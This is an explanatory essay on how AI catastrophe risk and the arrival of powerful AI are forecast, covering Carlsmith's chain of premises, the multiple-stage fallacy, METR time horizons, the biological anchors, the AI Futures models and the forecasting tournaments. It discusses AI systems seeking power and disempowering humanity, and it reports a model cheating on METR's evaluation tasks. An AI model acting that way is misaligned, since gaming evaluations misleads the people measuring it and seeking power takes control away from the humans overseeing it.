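The catastrophe premise is partly a question of ethics. Aschenbrenner put it at 50% because he thought the AI systems' values might be only slightly off, or even better than ours. Carlsmith points out that a good forecasting record doesn't make someone an authority on ethics. Readers who count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe can drop the premise, which raises the superforecasters' product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

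When asked directly about the whole chain, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual conditions. The product needn't match the direct estimate, just as ESPAI's medians didn't add up to 100%. The superforecasters' answers to other questions are harder to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, and the answers are logically compatible, but Carlsmith doubts that the difference justifies such a large gap. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

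Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their track record on such long-range questions.

### How a chain misleads

Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If a forecaster sets all six probabilities a tenth too low, for example at 45% instead of 50%, the product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what it should be. Errors this small are hard to notice, and a general feeling of caution could easily produce them. Carlsmith says he tried to allow for two doubts in his numbers: very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI. He doesn't say how much he took off, but a tenth from each premise would have nearly halved his total.

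Premises can also depend on the same unknown. Suppose that two of them depend on how well governments and companies respond to early accidents. If the response is poor, each premise has a 90% chance of being true. If it is good, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who thinks a good and a poor response equally likely will put each premise at 50% when considering it alone, and 50% times 50% is 25%. But the chance that both are true is

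(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41.

The forecaster can still get the right answer by multiplying, but must notice that if the first premise is true, the response was probably poor. That raises the probability of the second premise to 82%, and 50% times 82% is 41%. Carlsmith's chain requires this kind of adjustment repeatedly. Anyone estimating disempowerment has to imagine a world in which people have already built APS systems, found them hard to align, deployed them anyway and failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. It would be a mistake to judge humanity's competence in that world by one's opinion of it today.

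### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this kind of mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but he was at 74% on prediction markets.

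Yudkowsky accepted that a low starting probability might have been reasonable, but he objected that Silver had probably pictured the later stages as they looked at the outset. A candidate who has survived four stages must be more popular than most people had thought, and so has a better chance at the fifth. *Multiple stage fallacy*, his reference page on the subject, adds that a determined person can find enough stages to make "almost any kind of proposition" look unlikely.

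Carlsmith lists three ways this could affect his own estimate. People may not fully account for earlier premises when they judge later ones. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the final estimate. And the conclusion can come true even if a premise is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Because of this last problem, he calls his 5% a lower bound.

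The name "multiple stage fallacy" is unfortunate, because splitting an event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities is mathematically sound. But people can choose the wrong stages or give them the wrong numbers. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied to Yudkowsky, who had also criticized one of Kaufman's step-by-step estimates. A reader of that exchange complained that none of the errors were obvious in Kaufman's numbers and that a critic should say which number is wrong and why. It is fair to ask the same of anyone who dismisses Carlsmith's 5% by naming the fallacy.

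People who don't split the question can make the opposite mistake. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people often fail to multiply probabilities at all when an outcome depends on a series of independent events. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 35%, which is lower than many people would guess. Carlsmith similarly argues in his own defense that an overall judgment can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't prove that another method is better.

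Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and was one of the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' direct estimate was also higher than the product of their figures. These differences could arise because long chains push estimates down or because people overestimate the risk when they judge it as a whole.

### Chains in the other direction

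Nate Soares, who gave the estimate of more than 77%, objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to happen. Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He prefers to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because asking only how to avoid a catastrophe may bias people toward low estimates.

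If people tend to give middling probabilities, their estimates depend heavily on whether they break survival or catastrophe into conditions. Suppose survival requires that researchers find a way to align powerful AI, that the method is affordable, that every leading developer uses it, that nobody steals or copies an unsafe system, and that all this continues for decades. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would put survival at 33% and catastrophe at 67%. If they instead listed five conditions for catastrophe and gave each 80% in the same way, they would put catastrophe at 33%.

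Carlsmith included a version of his argument that restates each premise in terms of things going well. This version doesn't test this objection, because he only reversed the original premises and subtracted each probability from 100%. Testing it would take a separate list of what survival requires, written by someone who hadn't already settled on an answer.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing separate routes to disaster can also inflate an estimate. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 10%. If a forecaster gives each route 5% because 1% feels dismissive, that chance rises to about 40%.

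### Spreading out the uncertainty

A single number for each premise doesn't show how unsure people are about it. Froolow's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) claims that including this uncertainty lowers the typical estimate from almost 19% to 1.6%. Froolow, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI.

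Froolow used a modified form of Carlsmith's chain to survey 42 readers of websites where people often discuss AI risk. Respondents assumed that AGI had been invented, and the questions set no deadline. One new step required that nobody had deliberately given the AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%. When Froolow asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. The gap was wider among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their figures were 29.6% from multiplying and 39.1% from the direct question.

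Froolow then created 5,000 artificial respondents. For each one, a program picked a real respondent's answer to each of the six questions, choosing at random each time, and multiplied the six answers. The resulting risk was below 3% for about half of the artificial respondents and 50% or more for about 5%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilizations.

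The results cluster at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. Lowering one to 10% reduces the product to 0.8%, and then raising another to 100% only brings it back to 1.3%.

This lowers the typical result but not the mean. In a simpler case, two premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, but this time they vary independently. Their product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, each equally likely. The median is 9% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 13%, but the mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. As one critic of the essay argued, the mean gives the fair betting odds for someone who doesn't know which case is real.

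Froolow's 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds from 5,000 simulation results, while the simple mean of the same results was 9.6%. Froolow prefers the geometric mean but would rather people looked at the whole spread. The spread could be useful to a funder, since finding out whether the risk is tiny or enormous may be very valuable. But it comes from disagreement among 42 people, so it doesn't justify the essay's conclusion that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

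Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between one person's answers at different steps. Another critic imagined one person who gives 10% at all six steps and another who gives 99% at all six. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a program mixes their answers at random, the mean drops to 2.6%, because almost every artificial respondent combines answers from both people and so has at least one 10%.

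Froolow concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated. In response to critics, Froolow also multiplied each real respondent's answers together without mixing in answers from other respondents.

| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers lowered the simple mean by almost half. Switching to the geometric mean then lowered the estimate by a further factor of six, so most of the "dissolving" comes from the choice of average.

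### Working backward from a total

A chain looks like a way of getting from separate judgments to a total, but people can also start with the total. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this openly. They are economists, and their chain has four probabilities: that AI capable of doing all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in society (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, it can't be corrected when they later turn out to be flawed (p₄). Doom can happen in either of the last two ways, so

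p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner then chose values for the components that roughly reproduce the totals attributed to well-known people. The table gives four of their examples. They stress that the component values are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named.

| Whose total | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Result | Total to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
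| Geoffrey Hinton | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 50% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Countless combinations of the four probabilities produce the same total. The values in Amodei's row would match Bengio's 20% as well as those in Bengio's own row, even though they describe a different future, in which the technology is certain to arrive but probably won't take over. If Growiec and Prettner had used the 10% to 20% that Hinton has given elsewhere, they would have needed different components for him, so the close match between 48% and 50% is not evidence that 50% is right.

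Growiec and Prettner don't present it as evidence. They call the components rough guesses and say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities, although Carlsmith's reviewers had answered closely related questions. They mainly ask how much society should pay to reduce the risk, and conclude that even a low probability of doom would justify spending much more on safety.

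It is harder to notice when someone adjusts the inputs without saying so. A person who already feels that the risk is about 5% can look at a product of 15%, decide that one premise seemed high, and lower it. Sometimes that is a sensible correction, but the final product then partly reflects the feeling it was supposed to test. Carlsmith also offers a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He says he tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions, so we can learn little from the agreement. Kokotajlo's mismatch between 44% and 65% is more informative. It would help if forecasters wrote down an overall probability first, then estimated the premises, and published both without changing either.

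## Models and trend lines for the arrival of powerful AI

The first premise in Carlsmith's chain is that developers will be able to build powerful AI by 2070. The best-known models for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive either extend a measured trend or simulate how quickly AI companies will improve their own systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025.

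METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

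β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If α were 5 and β were 1, with t in minutes, the horizon would be 32 minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take to do a task, and AI agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success is about even across tasks of that length overall, but it varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so two hours is the time a new hire would need, and someone who already knew the project might need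 much less.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. On a logarithmic scale, this trend is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. The doubling time was about seven months for models released between 2019 and early 2025, but since 2024 it has been about four months.

The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's chart doubles every four months, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially after METR added much longer tasks. Models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems,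 its staff found none of the designs useful.

Whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four makes a large difference within a few years. Starting from one hour, the horizon would reach about 11 hours after 24 months at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one. After 48 months, it would reach about 116 hours at the slower rate and 4,096 hours at the faster one.

Exponential growth is also easy to dismiss early on, because the absolute gains are small at first. With a constant four-month doubling time, a one-minute horizon takes two years to reach about an hour, but only two more years to reach 68 hours.

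But the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the time people needed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

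### Where judgment enters the trend

Extrapolating METR's trend involves several choices, beginning with the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to the data because there has been no sign of a slowdown, and the lower half of an S looks just like an exponential. The data therefore can't rule out that growth will level off later.

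The human times are partly guesses too, since METR used an expert's value for the 29% of tasks where too few people succeeded or it had no valid timing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how errors in the human times affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the whole trend line shifts upward with the same slope, which would move the date of any milestone by about five months at a four-month doubling time.

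Statistical choices have smaller effects. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

The most capable models are the hardest to measure. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November 2026, and only 5 of those 228 tasks take people that long. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

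A forecaster also has to decide whether progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant, the trend would be about 20 months ahead of AI's performance on real work. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the trend less accurate for real work the further ahead anyone extends it.

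His comparison also has weaknesses. He inferred the models' METR time horizons from a different index, and he acknowledges the objections that some of the internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't released similar data, may be well ahead. Time horizons are also better evidence of how well AI does short, checkable software tasks than of whether it could run a research program.

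### Biological anchors

Before METR published its trend, the most influential timing model was one Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with the amount developers would be able to buy each year.

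She estimated the amount needed using six "biological anchors", each based on the human brain or on evolution. The table shows the weight she gave each one.

| Anchor | Computation needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short feedback | training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks with feedback within about 17 minutes | 20% |
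| Neural network, medium feedback | the same, with feedback after up to about 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long feedback | the same, with feedback after up to about 32 years | 15% |
| Genome | training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | what all animals' nervous systems performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. Several anchors depended on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. For this, Cotra drew on work by Carlsmith, whose best guess was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though he thought the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

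To estimate what developers could afford, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of American GDP. The model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

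Cotra had measurements of past computation prices and some data on how quickly algorithms had improved, but she guessed the weights, the length of feedback and companies' future willingness to spend. A simplified version of her assumptions shows how much these guesses matter. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the training that developers can afford grows about 2.5-fold a year. Each step up in feedback length multiplies the computation required by a thousand, which delays the date by about 8 years, or about 12 after spending stops growing.

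The assumption about algorithms was far too cautious, at least for language models. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 halved the computation language models needed about every eight months. Using that rate in the simplified version makes the amount of affordable training grow more than fivefold a year and nearly halves every waiting time.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for the arrival of powerful AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she had come to think AI could transform the world by automating AI research, which might not require training on tasks where feedback takes a very long time to arrive. Her recent forecasts of AI's software skills start from METR's time horizons.

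Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors are irrelevant to when AI will arrive. He argued that the computation AI needs depends on the algorithm, and that there is no reason to expect developers' algorithms to need about as much as the brain or evolution used. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once people can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain's computation in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for around 2010.

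Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that the model doesn't assume AI will work like a brain. If developers could afford as much computation as the anchors require, they would probably find some method that works, perhaps one that needs much less. He therefore treated the model's dates more as a rough upper bound than as a best guess. Defenders could point out that neural networks had been improving steadily as developers used more computation, and that there was no similar trend for watts.

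Karnofsky's defense of the anchors as an upper bound is reasonable, but it limits what they can show. An upper bound can be evidence against the view that powerful AI is centuries away, but it doesn't show whether 2030 is more likely than 2045. Yudkowsky's objection applies fully to the forecast of a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2052, which depends on treating the anchors as estimates.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

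*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, describes AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. An accompanying model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do everything the best programmers at an AI company do, but faster and more cheaply. A preliminary update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress by July 2026 had been about three quarters as fast as in the scenario.

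One version of the model extended METR's time horizons. It started from the current horizon, guessed the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and counted the doublings between them, n. If every doubling takes T months, the wait is n × T. The authors gave a little under half of their probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait is then

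T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

The model shortened these waits further to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and added time for making the system fast and cheap enough. A second version started from a test of AI research skills and added guesses about how long closing the remaining gaps would take. Both versions were simulations, and the authors chose the input ranges.

The table shows the two curves without the further adjustments. It uses an initial doubling time of five months and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

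| Current horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Wait at a constant rate | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 year | 13.0 | 65 months | 37 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 81 months | 41 months |
| 1 second | 1 year | 22.8 | 114 months | 45 months |

On the accelerating curve, the wait can never exceed 50 months, however far there is to go, because the horizon becomes infinite at that point. A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this a central objection in a long critique in June 2025. METR mainly measured the current horizon, but making it 900 times shorter adds only eight months to the wait on the accelerating curve, compared with 49 at a constant rate. The wait depends much more on the size of the acceleration, which nobody had measured. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%, the wait in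 the first row would be 49 months, and at 15% it would be 29.

Titotal also showed that very different curves fit METR's few data points about equally well, and that the accelerating curve in a graph the authors had shared publicly didn't match the one in their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since confirmed the error. In hindsight, the forecast looks more accurate when compared with the model than with the graph. By early 2026, 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph.

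In his reply, Lifland accepted several criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them at everything can't have a horizon of only a few months. A two-year project may also require much the same skills as a one-year project, which would make later doublings easier. He argued that forecasters have to rely on judgment when data are scarce, and that people who reject the model will still act on some guess about timing.

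Lifland's argument gives a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right amount. So titotal was right that the early dates came largely from an assumption. The forecasters' disagreements also suggest that the inputs mattered a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to a copy of its later article on Longterm Wiki.

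### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the model with the more detailed AI Futures Model, which simulates a feedback loop. AI capability depends on the amount of training computation and on how efficiently the software uses it. As AI improves, it does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. That speeds up research, which makes the software more efficient. Two factors limit this speedup, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power as well as labor.

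The main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human programmers. The original version used METR's trend to estimate how capable this AI would have to be. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

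New measurements and a changed guess both contributed to Kokotajlo's earlier date. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR revised its tasks and tested new models. He had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years, and he lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the longest 80% horizon in April 2026 as 1.5 hours. Reaching three years of work from there takes 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one, a difference of 18 months. The new guess, which requires only one year of work, shortens the wait by about 6 more months, to about 42. The full model gives earlier dates because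 it allows for acceleration.

Visitors to the model's website can enter their own values. The default inputs are Kokotajlo's, which replaced Lifland's to reduce public confusion, according to Longterm Wiki.

By August 2026 the authors had come to see serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. Uplift is the number of times faster that programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. In the simple version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

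months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The table changes one of his inputs at a time.

| Changed input | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 months |
| Uplift now is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
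| Doubling time is 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's surveys | 15 months |
| Uplift needed is 32, the full model's median | 25 months |

The guess about what an automated coder needs matters less here than it did with time horizons. The largest uncertainty is how much AI helps programmers today, which is measurable in principle, but the existing evidence is poor. METR thought its own study underestimated this help, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Surveys probably overestimate it. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

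### A surprise in November 2026

The model soon failed an important test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup. Readers can't check these estimates well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

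In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted these figures as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% in even the fastest version of their model.

They responded by keeping only the simulation runs that had a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

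Selecting runs in this way makes sense if the 1.7 speedup is accurate, but it treats that figure as known, when METR itself allowed for anything from 1.3 to 3. When a model gives an observation a probability below 4%, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The filtered runs also have the most unusual inputs, and the authors couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why the original model had missed. The February 2027 date therefore deserves much less confidence than the model's detail suggests.

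Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would be speeding up researchers if METR's estimate is right. Training computation also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve more than twice as fast, and she used a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power are equally important, improving software three times as fast requires 9 (3²) times as much labor. Further progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so she put the current speedup of researchers at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

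The square comes from assuming that labor and computing power matter equally. If labor accounted for 70% of the contribution, the same increase in software progress would take about 5 times as much labor. At 30%, it would take about 39 times as much. The staff's reports support Cotra's figure, but people have misjudged this kind of speedup before.

Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, gives superintelligence within a year if faster research keeps producing AI that speeds up research even more. It depends on AI's help growing faster than the problems get harder, and one year of faster progress at one company isn't enough to show that this will happen.

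### When forecasters override their models

Forecasters who build timing models often publish a second forecast, in which they use their judgment to adjust the model's output. In 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes and to leave out obstacles he hadn't thought of. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked closer to the truth. Three months later he was forecasting a more advanced milestone for 2027, earlier than either date for the superhuman coder.

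His colleague Brendan Halstead made a similar correction in August. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He based the adjustment on intuition, but he published both sets of figures, so readers can see how large it was.

In January 2026, Cotra made a forecast by adjusting a trend instead of a model. METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up. By early March, the estimate for the best model had already risen from 5 hours to about 12, and she thought her forecast had been much too low.

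Two people can also agree on the structure of a model and still disagree about the date. When a reader asked why Kokotajlo expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, Lifland replied in a comment on the AI Futures Project site. He listed several inputs on which they differed, but said the biggest difference outside the model was probably "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt it would take longer.

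Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output in August 2026. The methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue had given him nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw what the simple uplift model produced before he settled on his inputs for it.

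## What happens when forecasters who disagree exchange reasons

Most forecasters reach their estimates alone or among colleagues who share their outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and paid them to examine each other's reasons. Their estimates did not change much either time.

### The persuasion tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally reviewed other teams' forecasts.

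The institute could not award prizes in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, so for questions that ran past 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar describes in a summary of the AI results. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted others' answers most accurately earned the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasons, so participants gained from being persuasive.

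The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

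The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Most of that gap also appears in their estimates for the milder catastrophe. The superforecasters' extinction figure is 18% of their catastrophe figure, and the experts' is 25%, so the two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill hundreds of millions of people than about whether such a disaster would lead to extinction.

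Different expectations about timing explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. With the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. (These follow-up questions didn't require AI to be the cause.)

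The two groups were much closer on what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among risks to humanity, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why rational people might fail to agree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners. A theorem by Robert Aumann, summarized in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, shows why. If two rational people start with the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and each person's current estimate is common knowledge between them, their estimates must be identical, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence. But real people rarely start with the same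 probabilities, which is one reason to doubt that the theorem applies to practical disputes.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when no outcome could soon embarrass them. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. But someone who thinks the danger begins when AI surpasses humans would make the same forecasts without any bias. The same believers also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run, which is better evidence of a blind spot. The skeptics didn't have to fear an embarrassing outcome before 2100 either, so the same bias could have affected them.

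Participants with high reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts (five people), the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. This would favor the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting their peers are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on short-range questions, so neither has much reason to defer to the other on those.

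### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough. In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more support. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

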